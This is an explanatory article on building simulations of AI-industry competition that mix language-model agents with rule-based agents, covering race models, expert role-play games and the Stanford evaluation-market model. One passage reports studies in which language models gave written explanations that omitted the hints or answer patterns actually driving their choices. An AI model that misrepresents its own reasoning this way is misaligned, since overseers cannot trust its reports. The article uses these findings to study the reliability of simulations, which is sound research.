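# Combining language-model agents with rule-based agents in simulations of AI competition

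## What simulations of AI competition are and where language models enter them

Simulations of AI competition model how AI developers, and the governments, investors and customers around them, react to one another over time. One common form is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors each follow a decision procedure and their interactions produce the overall outcome. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes these models as made up of agents, an environment, and the interactions that link agents to the environment and to each other.

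Traditionally, the modeller writes rules for how each actor behaves. Since 2023, some researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to make some of the decisions, while rules still determine the rest of the simulation.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing to finish a product that takes six steps of work. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A developer that chooses Safe moves forward one step, while one that chooses Unsafe skips the safety checks and moves 1.5 steps. The first to reach six wins a prize, but may lose it in an accident if it ever chose Unsafe. The chance of an accident is 60% multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

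The program stores each developer's position and its count of Unsafe rounds as the state. A decision rule turns the state into a choice. Developer A goes Unsafe when it is behind and Safe otherwise, while developer B always goes Unsafe. After each pair of choices, the program updates the state and begins the next round.

| Round | A chooses | A's position | B chooses | B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
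| 1 | Safe | 1.0 | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | 2.5 | Unsafe | 3.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | 4.0 | Unsafe | 4.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | 5.5 | Unsafe | 6.0 |

B wins after four rounds, all of them Unsafe, so it faces the full 60% chance of an accident. The program uses a random draw to decide whether one happens. A number called the seed fixes the program's draws, so the same seed always gives the same result. Across a thousand runs with different seeds, B would keep its prize in roughly 400.

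If B instead starts Safe and then copies A's previous move, A never falls behind and both companies play Safe throughout. They finish level after six rounds with no risk of an accident. A follows the same rule in both races, but it cuts corners in three rounds out of four in the first and in none of the second. Effects like this are the reason for running the model, since nobody could predict them from A's rule alone.

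A and B are rule-based agents, whose decisions come from formulas or if-then rules that the modeller wrote. To turn A into a language-model actor, the modeller replaces its rule with code that writes a short prompt for a language model. The prompt starts with a persona, which is an instruction to play developer A, followed by the rules of the race, both positions and the last round's moves. It ends with a request for one word, Safe or Unsafe. The program extracts that word from the reply and handles it as it handled the old rule's output. Since the language model keeps no record of earlier rounds by itself, the program can also save notes, such as a summary of the race so far, and add them to the next prompt.

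The result is a hybrid model, a simulation in which language models make some decisions and written rules determine the rest. An actor's planner is the component that chooses its actions, either a language model or a set of rules. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models play a race much like this one, and a game engine computes progress and payoffs. This division also fits older thinking about software agents. *A survey of multi-agent geosimulation methodologies* (Padilla and Dávila, 2025) describes an agent by its beliefs, goals, plans and history, among other parts, and concludes that a language model can serve as a component if it has a defined place in perception, memory, planning or action.

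Ground truth is any quantity that the simulation stores but no actor may see, such as a developer's real capability. It should stay out of every prompt. In the small race, the modeller could treat the 60% figure as ground truth, and both developers would then have to guess how dangerous their shortcuts are.

### The actors and the questions

Real competition in AI involves more than two developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of actor: the companies that build models, the organisations that test them, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Work on international rivalry adds states, which can subsidise, spy on or nationalise companies.

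The oldest question in this literature is whether racing erodes safety. Other questions concern a single policy or design choice, such as what happens if developers must disclose their progress. Disclosure could backfire in the two-developer race, where A cuts corners only because it can see that B is ahead. Dave and colleagues ask what changes when a testing organisation keeps its questions secret instead of publishing them. Observation rarely settles these questions, because nobody can watch the same industry with and without the rule. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use theory in *To regulate or not* partly because data on the race are hard to get.

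### Mathematical race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model. It has n teams, each with a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

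In a Nash equilibrium of the model, no team gains by changing its choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take complete precautions, while five teams settle at s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

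Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams have more information. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the formulas give a risk of zero when neither team's capability is known, 1/3 when each team knows only its own, and 5/12 when each knows both. In the last case, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is, and it drops precautions when the gap is small. When μ and enmity are both low, however, open information can be safer than private.

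These results come from a model in which each team chooses s only once, so no team can react to what another did earlier. Every team also has the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues list varying enmity, fuzzy information and a process that unfolds over time as possible refinements.

The round structure comes from Han and colleagues, whose race takes W rounds at normal speed. Playing Safe lowers a player's payoff in each round, while an Unsafe player avoids that loss and moves s times as fast (s now stands for speed). The first player to finish a round earns a small benefit b, and the first to finish the race earns a prize B. Tied players share these rewards. An Unsafe player may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. The probability of a setback is a maximum, p_r, multiplied by the share of rounds the player has played Unsafe, the same risk rule as in the two-developer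 example above. In each round, a monitor may also catch an Unsafe player, which then earns nothing for that round.

This model uses evolutionary game theory. Each player in a population of 100 holds one of three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or Safe at first and then a copy of the opponent's last move. Players do not calculate an equilibrium, but tend to imitate those who earn more and occasionally try another strategy at random. The model's output is the long-run share of each strategy.

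For a short race with a very large prize, two thresholds decide the result, and we can find both by comparing players' earnings. If we count only the prize and measure earnings per round in units of B/W, two Safe players split the prize and get 1/2 each. Two Unsafe players also split it, but they finish s times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p_r, so each gets s(1 − p_r)/2 on average. Both players therefore earn more if both are Safe than if both are Unsafe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s.

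The behaviour that spreads by imitation can differ from the one that is better for the group. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Safe player gets nothing and the Unsafe player gets s(1 − p_r). If an opponent is equally likely to be either type, Safe earns more on average only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, safe development is better for the group when p_r is above 0.33, but it spreads only when p_r is above 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads. Between the two thresholds, the population becomes Unsafe even though everyone would do better if all were Safe.

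Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, regulating unsafe behaviour helps only in the middle band and may do harm below it. This conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff across the racing population. They report that the result still holds when one racer's setback also harms the others.

A more general weakness is that the set of strategies is fixed, so a behaviour the modeller leaves out can never appear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people play a version of the race, and added a fourth strategy to interpret the results, in which a player starts Unsafe and then copies the other player. Adding strategies is easy enough with two players and two actions, but Dave and colleagues argue that formal game theory becomes intractable when the model includes funders, regulators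 and customers who each see different things.

### Role-play with experts

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game for human players about the race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to at most two policy actions, which it describes in its own words rather than choosing from a menu. It also divides its research effort across a tree of possible technologies. Teams make these decisions without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and running scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power.

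Players made moves that few programmers would have written in advance, such as signing a treaty against further capability research and then continuing it in secret. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team ever delayed deployment of the most advanced kind of AI over imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost every game. This last result is the hardest to dismiss, because many of the players already knew about AI risk and had spoken up for safety in their roles.

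The evidence is still weak. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They recruited players largely by word of mouth, from circles already interested in AI strategy. Some of the patterns were also built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies outrun governments unless governments act early, and then observed that companies outran governments in most games. Answering a question about a disclosure rule would also require replaying a session with the same people, the same dice and only that rule changed, which is impossible.

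### Language models as players

A language model can respond to a situation described in words, somewhat as a role-player does, and a program can call it as often as the budget allows. In a survey written at the end of 2023, Gao and colleagues explained why this appealed to modellers. Most earlier agents reacted directly to their surroundings and did poorly at tasks that need long-term planning, and an agent built for one setting, such as a financial market, could be useless in another. A language model can act without a rule for every case, exchange messages with other agents and take on different roles. These arguments were mostly about what language models might make possible, and the survey lists evaluation as an open challenge.

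*CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models in simulated competition between firms. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to run two restaurants in a virtual town and to play their 50 customers, for up to 15 simulated days. Each day, each restaurant's manager received its accounts, the latest customer comments, and its rival's menu and customer numbers. The manager then chose from a set list of operations, such as changing the menu or hiring a chef, and the program stored a summary of these actions for use on later days. A formula set the quality of each dish as half the ratio of cost to price, plus half the chef's salary divided by 5,000.

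The restaurants copied each other in every run, and popular ones tended to become more popular. Zhao and colleagues also report that competition improved the food, but food in this simulation can improve only through a thinner margin or a better-paid chef, because the formula for its quality contains nothing else. The experiment was small because each run cost about $50 with individual customers and $90 with groups. They ran nine of the first kind and six of the second.

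Other researchers have since applied the method to states and to AI companies. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a single language model plays six anonymous states through 14 turns of a conflict, choosing from 30 set actions. Dave and colleagues call the approach generative agent-based modelling and build on 2023 work by Park and colleagues and by Vezhnevets and colleagues. Their simulation, the Stanford evaluation-market model, covers six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media actor, four types of funder and 51 customer segments over 40 monthly rounds. Language models can make the strategic decisions of the developers, the regulator and the funders, while rules run the scoring, the customers and the market. Dave and colleagues treat the output as a source of hypotheses to test elsewhere rather than as a forecast.

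## Choosing which decisions to give to a language model

Anyone who builds a hybrid model has to choose which decisions the language model makes and which the rules make. The language model could make every decision, including how many customers leave a developer after an accident, or it could make only one. Dave and colleagues call this a central design question for the method. In their Stanford evaluation-market model, language models make only the strategic decisions, such as how a developer splits its budget.

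### What language models offer

Companies often react to text, such as a rival's promise to delay a release, a newspaper report of an accident, or a regulator's draft law. A language model can read this text directly, but a rule-based agent can't use it until someone turns it into numbers or labels, and that person has to guess in advance which details will matter.

How much a language model adds depends on how much text the simulation contains. In the Stanford model, either a language model or a set of rules can make a developer's decisions, and both receive the same market information, including the developer's recent incidents and the state of media coverage. If the coverage is labelled "crisis", the rules move four percentage points of the budget from research to safety. Responding to a label like this doesn't require a language model. Language models are more useful where actors send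 each other messages, because how much weight a promise deserves depends on its wording and on whether the sender kept the last one.

A language model can also make a choice for which nobody has written a rule. *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a dissertation from Virginia Tech, recommends the method for behaviour that "resists clean mathematical specification". Its agents decide each day of an epidemic whether to stay home or go out. There are only two options, but it is hard to write down how people choose between them. The Stanford model similarly has no rule for changing the priority that each developer gives to each benchmark (a standard test of AI models). Under the replacement rules, these priorities keep their starting values for the whole run, whereas a language model can revise them every month.

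Players of Intelligence Rising invented moves that were on no list, such as breaking a treaty in secret, and a human facilitator had to decide what followed. Without a facilitator, either an existing rule must cover the consequences of a move or a language model must make them up. In the Stanford simulation, a developer's plan consists of budget shares and priorities, so no developer can merge with a rival or steal its code, even if that would be a good strategy.

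A language model also does not always act sensibly when its instructions leave gaps. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) replaced the ants' rules in a standard ant-colony simulation with prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The ants look for food, carry it to the nest and lay a scent trail that other ants can follow. The first prompt described this task in general terms, and the ants often ignored the trails or walked away from the stronger scent. The colony did not forage properly until the ninth version of the prompt, which gave the ants if-then rules in English for which scent to follow when carrying food, which to follow when not carrying food, and what to do when they smelled nothing. A newer model might need less help than GPT-4o, but a modeller would have to test that.

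Finally, a language model can explain each choice in writing. Dave and colleagues use these explanations to examine why their actors behave as they do. A rule produces no such explanation, although researchers can inspect its logic directly.

A model's explanation can leave out what drove its choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and they justified their wrong answers in writing while almost never mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave newer models questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and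 DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Neither experiment involved simulated companies, but a strategy prompt also contains many details that could sway a choice without appearing in the explanation.

Written reasoning can still affect a decision if it comes first. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues also used GPT-4o to control some birds in a simulated flock, where each bird must work out which way to turn. The model made many mistakes when it returned only a heading, and fewer when it had to write a rationale first. However, the rationale can be wrong even when the answer is right. In one sample reply in the paper, the bird should turn towards its neighbour's position, at about 172 degrees, but the rationale uses the direction in which the neighbour is flying, 248 degrees. The answer is still correct because both directions are clockwise from the bird's heading and the bird may turn by only three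 degrees at this step.

A modeller can test the explanation a language model gives for a decision. If the model's output attributes a simulated developer's increase in safety spending to a rival's accident, the modeller can delete the accident from the prompt, keep everything else the same and run it several times. The explanation gains support if the extra spending disappears. This kind of test is almost never possible with a real company.

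### What rules offer

When an actor follows a rule, the modeller knows what it will do in any situation. For example, after one critical incident, the most severe kind, a rule-based Stanford developer moves 12 percentage points of its budget from research to safety in that round, another 4.8 in the next and another 1.9 in the one after, unless it reaches a spending limit. A critic who thinks that companies forget accidents more slowly can change the number that sets this decline and run the simulation again. A language model has no such number, and although the critic could rewrite the prompt, nobody can predict what the new wording will do.

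Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025) reviews research that puts language models into agent-based models. An earlier version, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), concludes that most of this work does too little to check its simulations against reality. It also argues that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, because they are black boxes whose results are hard to interpret, standardise and repeat.

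*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) argues that modellers often want to study situations that have never occurred, and that a language model is most likely to fail there because its training data contain nothing like them. A licensing system for advanced AI would be such a case. The modeller's own rule for that case would also be a guess, but everyone could see what it was. The paper accepts that language models may be better at capturing unspoken social norms, and at producing plausible behaviour in loosely structured situations where a modeller could not specify every condition.

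A visible rule can still be a bad one. We have no data showing that a critical incident should move 12 points of a budget instead of 6 or 20. This is why being able to fit rules to data matters so much. To fit a rule, the modeller adjusts its numbers until the simulation's output matches what happened. *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulation of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. It fits the rate at which contacts spread infection, and two numbers in a labour-market formula, to recorded cases and unemployment.

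In that simulation, a language model decides whether people isolate and whether they work, and fitting the simulation to past data does not change the language model. The labour-market formula multiplies people's willingness to work by one of the fitted numbers. If the language model overestimated everyone's willingness by 20%, a lower fitted number would cancel the error and the output would still match the past data. But if it wrongly estimated how people respond to a government payment, the simulation could fit the past data well and still give a wrong forecast for a new payment.

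Fitting to data is mostly a theoretical possibility for AI developers. Dave and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot observe a developer's true capability or how it divides its research effort. There are also only a few leading developers, so even complete records would give few examples to learn from. Fitting is more promising for customers because there are many of them, and surveys and sales figures record some of their behavior.

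Rules are also faster and cheaper to run. A single run with ten ants over 1,000 steps needs 10,000 calls to a language model, and Jimenez-Romero and colleagues name computing time and fees as the two main drawbacks of their approach. A modeller can avoid most of this by using the language model before the run instead of during it. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* suggests asking one to propose rules based on theory, case studies or interviews, which the modeller would then check and hard-code. So far few researchers have used language models outside the running simulation. Of the 22 studies in that paper's review, 20 used them mainly in building the model, particularly to power the agents.

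### Four ways to combine them

Adornetto et al. (2025), in *Generative Agents in Agent-Based Modeling*, describe traditional agent-based models as simple but powerful tools for studying complex systems. Agents based on language models can hold conversations and behave believably, but they also create new validation problems. Adornetto et al. therefore recommend hybrid designs together with systematic validation. Hybrids reduce the work of validation because the modeller doesn't have to check a language model for decisions left to rules. Researchers have divided decisions between rules and language models in at least four ways.

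In the Stanford arrangement, each developer's language model chooses a plan, and formulas determine what the plan achieves. For instance, research progress grows with the square root of the budget, so a developer with four times the money makes only twice the progress, other things being equal, and the language model can't argue for a different result. Rules also update each developer's beliefs about what the benchmarks reward, using the difference between its expected and actual scores.

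Dave and colleagues chose this division partly because language-model actors tend to behave too much alike, and partly to keep cause and effect traceable in the rest of the simulation. As a result, developers can respond only in ways built into the formulas. The six developers can't go out of business, and new ones can't enter the market.

In a **mixed population**, some actors of the same type use rules and others use a language model. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues compared three colonies of ten ants, running each colony five times. One had only rule-based ants, one had only GPT-4o ants and one had five of each.

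| Colony | Average food collected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | about 85 | about 20 |
| GPT-4o only | about 85 | about 7 |
| Half and half | about 95 | about 12 |

The mixed colony's gain of 10 units could easily be luck, because the standard error of the difference is about 10 units against the rules-only colony and about 6 against the GPT-4o colony. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that rules may handle the familiar parts of the task while the language model adapts to the uncertain ones, but five runs are too few to support this. They also call for longer runs. The equal scores of the rules-only and GPT-4o colonies are not strong evidence that the two methods work equally well, because the prompt went through nine versions until the GPT-4o ants behaved much as the rule-based ones did.

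The bird experiment is more informative about mixing the two kinds of agent. GPT-4o controlled five birds in a flock of 30, and these five stayed near the edge and rarely collided with others. A typical GPT-4o bird had 5.4 close neighbours flying in a similar direction, compared with 9.4 for the rule-based birds around it and 11.2 for birds in a flock with only rule-based birds. The 25 rule-based birds therefore also behaved differently when GPT-4o controlled the other five.

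In a simulation of AI competition, a modeller could use a language model to run one developer and rules to run its rivals. This would take little compute and would show how the language model performs against opponents whose behaviour is fully known. But if that developer won more often, the cause might be its starting position rather than the language model. The modeller would have to assign the language model to each developer in turn to separate the two effects.

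**A few language-model archetypes for a large population.** Chopra and colleagues simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers and could not call a language model for each one, so they added archetypes to AgentTorch, an open-source framework for very large agent-based models. People who would receive the same prompt share an archetype, and the language model answers once for each archetype instead of once for each person. The prompt gives an age, a gender, a location and an income, along with local case numbers, how long the pandemic has lasted and any government payment. The model answers yes or no to whether this person would isolate at home, or would work.

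The program asks each question several times for each archetype and uses the share of yes answers as a probability. If seven of ten replies are yes, each member of the archetype has a 70% chance of isolating, decided by a separate random draw. With K archetypes, A questions and M repeats, a round needs K × A × M calls, whatever the population size. Twelve archetypes, two questions and ten repeats would take 240 calls a month, compared with 16.8 million if every New Yorker answered both questions once. When the true probability is 70%, ten repeats give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a hundred repeats would cut this to about 5.

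Chopra and colleagues report that archetypes outperformed both simple rules and individual language-model agents. The individual agents ran in smaller populations because of their cost, so this comparison reflects population size as well as behaviour. Archetypes are also limited because two people in the same group differ only by chance, and neither has a personal history that affects later choices. This may be acceptable for customers choosing a chatbot, but a developer's next move often depends on its own past promises and failures.

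**A language model can also decide what happens.** Concordia, a software library that Vezhnevets and colleagues released in 2023, works like a tabletop role-playing game. An actor describes in ordinary language what it wants to do, and a component called the Game Master judges whether the action is plausible and describes the result. The Game Master also relies on a language model, but the modeller can make it keep exact records of quantities such as money or votes.

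This design allows moves that nobody anticipated. A developer could hire away a rival's chip designers, and the Game Master would determine the effect on both companies. But if the same move succeeds in one run and fails in the next, there may be no rule to explain why. When a modeller compares two policies, some of the difference in results could come from variation in how the Game Master judged events. Concordia is therefore better for exploring what actors might try than for measuring the effect of one rule.

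A 2026 simulation of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) falls between Concordia and the Stanford model in how much it leaves to language models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete over three yearly turns, and each company's own language model makes its decisions. A company can take up to two actions a turn from a list of seven, including buying computing power, investing money and lobbying its government. Rules increase each country's supply of computing power, trigger scheduled shocks such as new tariffs, limit purchases and share out computing power when companies request more than is available. They also calculate each company's income from its influence and computing power.

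Three panels, each made up of three language models, do the judging. One panel checks proposed actions before they take effect. Another scores how well each company behaved and how prosperous the world is, and the third adjusts the values of the American and Chinese governments by up to five points a turn on a 100-point scale. The models first used on these panels struggled with the arithmetic of resource limits, and the builders had to switch to newer ones. Ordinary code could have enforced those limits exactly. The scoring raises a deeper problem, because a company's conduct score counts towards its overall result. When the builders gave this score more weight, companies showed more restraint in the race for computing power. A finding that companies cooperate would therefore depend partly on how the judges score conduct and how much weight the builders give that score.

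### A test for each decision

It helps to ask the same questions about every decision in a planned simulation. Does the choice depend on text that would lose important meaning if reduced to labels? Can the modeller list the options? Are there data for fitting a rule? How many actors make the choice, and how often? Does an error in one round carry over into the next?

A language model can still be used when the decision has a list of options, as the epidemic agents show, and the list makes its replies much easier to process. Without a list, the modeller also needs someone or something to judge the results. Good data are a reason to use a rule instead, provided that they cover the kind of situation the simulation will explore.

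Errors that carry over from one round to the next are the most dangerous, because even small ones grow. The market in the Stanford model expands by 3% a round, which makes it 3.3 times its original size after 40 rounds. If a language model updated the market and made it grow by 5% instead, it would end up 7 times its original size, even though each round's figure would look reasonable.

The table applies the questions to the main decisions in an example simulation with five AI developers, one regulator and 10,000 customers, running for 40 rounds.

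| Decision | Depends on text? | Options listable? | Data for a rule? | Actors | Do errors carry over? | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' strategy | Yes, if rivals make statements | Mostly | Very little | 5 | Yes, through capability and money | Language model with fixed limits |
| Regulator's response | Often | Yes | Little | 1 | Yes, it can affect every developer | Language model choosing from a list |
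| Customers' choice of product | Rarely | Yes | Some | 10,000 | Partly, through market share | Rule |
| Capability, income and market size | No | Not a choice | Some | None | Yes, directly | Rule |

At one call per decision, the developers and the regulator need 6 × 40 = 240 calls. Giving the customers language models as well would add 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 calls. Nearly all of the budget would go to the customers' decisions, which involve little text and are the easiest to find data for.

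The extra language-model calls might not make the customers more accurate. Suppose each customer chooses between two equally good products. If their choices are independent, the random error in a product's market share is only about half a percentage point with 10,000 customers. But if one language model plays all of them and has a five-point bias towards the more famous company, adding more customers won't reduce that bias.

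If customers do need to react to news, the modeller could use a design that needs fewer calls. Asking 20 customer archetypes one question each month, with ten repeats, would take 8,000 calls over the whole run. Alternatively, a language model could read each month's news once and rate how much it should worry customers, and a rule could turn the rating into lost sales. That would take 40 calls, and the modeller could read and correct every rating.

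The choice is less clear for the regulator than it appears in the table. There is only one regulator, so its mistakes do not average out, and a rule such as "audit any developer with two major incidents in six months" would be easy to write. The choice should depend on the purpose of the simulation. Someone studying how developers respond to regulation should probably use the rule, so that every run has the same regulator. A language model is worth the effort for studying how a regulator might respond to lobbying or public promises, because the text is the subject of the study.

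## Connecting language-model actors to a rule-based world

Two pieces of code connect a language model to the rules, one that writes the prompts and one that parses the replies. Mistakes in either can distort the results as much as a bad rule, and they are easy to miss because the simulation usually keeps running. Dave and colleagues describe both in detail, so one round of their Stanford evaluation-market model is a good example.

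### One round of the Stanford model

The actors take their turns in the same order every month.

| Step | Who or what | Planner | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six developers | Language model | Each sets its budget and research priorities, and the program updates its capabilities |
| 2 | Evaluator | Rules | It scores every developer and publishes a leaderboard |
| 3 | Developers' beliefs | Rules | The program revises what each developer thinks the benchmarks reward |
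| 4 | Incidents and media | Rules and random draws | Accidents occur, and a news outlet covers the month |
| 5 | 51 customer segments | Rules | Some customers switch developer |
| 6 | Regulator | Language model | It intervenes or does nothing |
| 7 | Four types of funder | Language model | They divide their capital among the developers |

In a rules-only run, rules also make the decisions in steps 1, 6 and 7. An optional setting lets a language model run the evaluator, but the customers and the media follow rules in every version.

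The program stores a developer's capability as six numbers between 0 and 1. Orion Labs, one of the six fictional developers, starts with 0.52 for reasoning, 0.48 for coding, 0.50 for knowledge, 0.42 for safety, 0.52 for communication and 0.12 for agentic work (using tools to finish tasks with many steps). Each benchmark gives the six numbers different weights, which no actor can see. The General Capability benchmark puts most of its weight on reasoning (0.35), knowledge (0.30) and communication (0.20). Multiplying each of Orion's starting capabilities by its weight and adding the results gives an expected score of 0.498. The evaluator adds random noise to this and publishes the new score only if it beats Orion's previous best.

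A developer's chance of an incident depends partly on how it spends its money. The monthly chance starts at 20%, and the program multiplies this by (1 − 1.5 × the share of the budget spent on safety) and by (0.3 + 1.5 × the developer's market share). It also adjusts for market size, past incidents and sanctions. If Orion has 30% of the market in the first month and spends 15% of its budget on safety, its chance of an incident is about 11.6%. Spending 30% on safety would lower this to about 8.3%. The formula uses safety spending rather than safety capability, so even a developer with a very safe model becomes more likely to have an incident if it cuts its safety budget.

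A critical incident always makes the headlines, while other events compete for six places. Bad coverage makes more customers look at other products but doesn't directly lower their satisfaction. The 51 customer segments combine 17 types of use with three types of behaviour. A segment's satisfaction depends on the developer's true capabilities in the areas the segment needs, with a penalty for incidents and a small adjustment for cost. Its expectations of each developer combine leaderboard scores with experience, with scores weighted at 85% for the most trusting customers and 25% for the least trusting.

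The regulator sees the month's incidents and headlines before it acts, and the funders also see what the regulator did. Their decisions reach the developers at the start of the next round. For instance, an audit lowers a developer's research efficiency by 15% for three rounds.

In one run that Dave and colleagues describe, the market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, and the company had recovered to about 68% of the market by round 40. A language model chose the audit, but rules determined how many customers left and what the audit cost the company.

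### What a developer can see

The program divides information into three levels. Every actor can see public information, such as scores and market shares. Only its owner can see private information, such as a developer's beliefs and strategy. Ground truth includes true capabilities, the benchmarks' weights and customers' true satisfaction. The code that writes the prompts never reads from the part of the program that stores ground truth.

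A developer's prompt has a fixed part and a monthly part. The fixed part describes the job of a company's strategy team, the three areas of spending and the ways in which benchmarks report their scores. It ends with a short persona. The monthly part contains:

- the developer's latest benchmark scores, how they changed, and its current priority for each benchmark
- rivals' announcements and the largest movements in scores
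- headlines from the last two months
- up to three of its own incidents from the previous month
- its market share, budget split and funding
- the three things its users need most, in order
- any large change in what it believes a benchmark tests
- its own notes from the last two months

The prompt leaves out rivals' budgets, the funders' reasons and the benchmarks' true weights. It also has no section on the regulator's interventions, so a developer run by a language model may notice slower progress after an audit without learning the cause.

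The rule planner responds to interventions by moving two percentage points of the budget from research and development (R&D) to safety for each intervention against the developer in the last five rounds, up to six points. Both planners draw on the same market record, but the language model receives less of it in its prompt than the rules use. If the two planners react differently to an audit, the reason may therefore be the information they receive rather than how they use it.

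### What the language model returns

The language model has to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. For each of R&D, safety and product, it chooses "much_less", "less", "same", "more" or "much_more". It uses the same scale to set its priority for each benchmark. It then writes a memo of one or two sentences for its own later use, and an explanation of up to 250 words.

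This scale makes the reply easy to process. If the language model returned percentages, it might return 60, 25 and 20, which add up to 105, and the program would need a rule for what to cut. With the five-step scale, the model chooses a direction and the program works out budget shares that add up to 100%. Dave and colleagues have published their code, but their paper does not give the size of a step, which limits how quickly a developer can respond to an accident. If "much_more" added only five points, no language model could match the rule planner's 12-point shift after a critical incident.

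The prompt asks the model to fill in every decision before it writes the explanation, so that the decisions are not lost if a long answer is cut off. The reasoning in the explanation can therefore have helped the model decide only if the model reasoned privately before answering. In a simulation by Jimenez-Romero and colleagues, birds made fewer mistakes when the model gave its rationale before its decision. A modeller could protect the decisions and still let the model reason first by allowing a longer reply and putting a short analysis before the decisions.

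Other actors have different reply formats. The regulator picks one of six interventions or none, and may name a company as its target. Funders return whole-dollar amounts that must not exceed their available capital, so the language model does have to do some arithmetic for them.

### Why the program does the arithmetic

Language models make mistakes, which is one reason to leave arithmetic to the program. Barai, Eidenbenz and Santhi (2025), in *Scalable, Symbiotic, AI and Non-AI Agent Based Parallel Discrete Event Simulations*, asked a small model from Meta, with eight billion parameters, to sort a list of ten numbers. It succeeded in six out of ten attempts. Larger models make far fewer errors of this kind.

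Even if the language model never made a mistake, a formula would still have the advantage of treating every developer alike. In the Stanford model, a developer's budget comes from its customers and its funders:

budget = market share × 5 × market size + outside funding

The program then converts the budget into research progress:

effective budget = √budget × efficiency × (1 − mean capability)

Suppose Orion has 30% of the market in the first month and no outside funding. The market size starts at 1, so its budget is 0.30 × 5 × 1 = 1.5. Efficiency is 0.1, and the mean of Orion's six starting capabilities is 0.427.

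effective budget = √1.5 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.427) ≈ 0.070

Progress slows as capability rises. With a mean capability of 0.58, the original budget would give only about 0.051.

The paper is inconsistent about which budget goes under the square root. The printed formula uses the whole budget, but the table of parameters refers to the R&D budget. Orion spends 55% of its money on R&D at the start, so using the R&D budget would give 0.052 instead of 0.070. Moving money from R&D to safety would also lower a developer's effective budget in that version, but not in the printed formula. Someone rebuilding the model would have to check the code.

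The program divides a developer's research effort among the six capabilities, giving 80% of the weight to what the developer believes the benchmarks reward and 20% to what its customers need. Every developer has the same weights, and no planner can change them. A language model can therefore choose which benchmarks to pursue, but it can't choose to ignore them and build what customers want. To serve customers better, it can only spend more on product, which gives the developer a more reliable picture of their needs.

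OpenCore, the developer that releases its models openly, keeps only a tenth of the usual income from customers, but its budget never falls below 1. Without outside funding, it would need about 61% of the market in the final round for its income to exceed that minimum. Its budget therefore barely depends on how well it competes, whichever planner is in charge.

### One critical incident under each planner

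Suppose Orion has one critical incident and none of the other planning rules applies. It starts with 55% of its budget in R&D, 15% in safety and 30% in product. The rule planner first moves 12 points from R&D to safety, then each month moves 0.4 times as much as the month before, so the total approaches 12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 points.

The program phases in each new budget to represent the time a company needs to carry out a decision. Each month, it applies the average of the last three budgets the developer chose.

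| Month after the incident | Points moved to safety | Safety share chosen | Safety share applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 34.5% | 33.3% |

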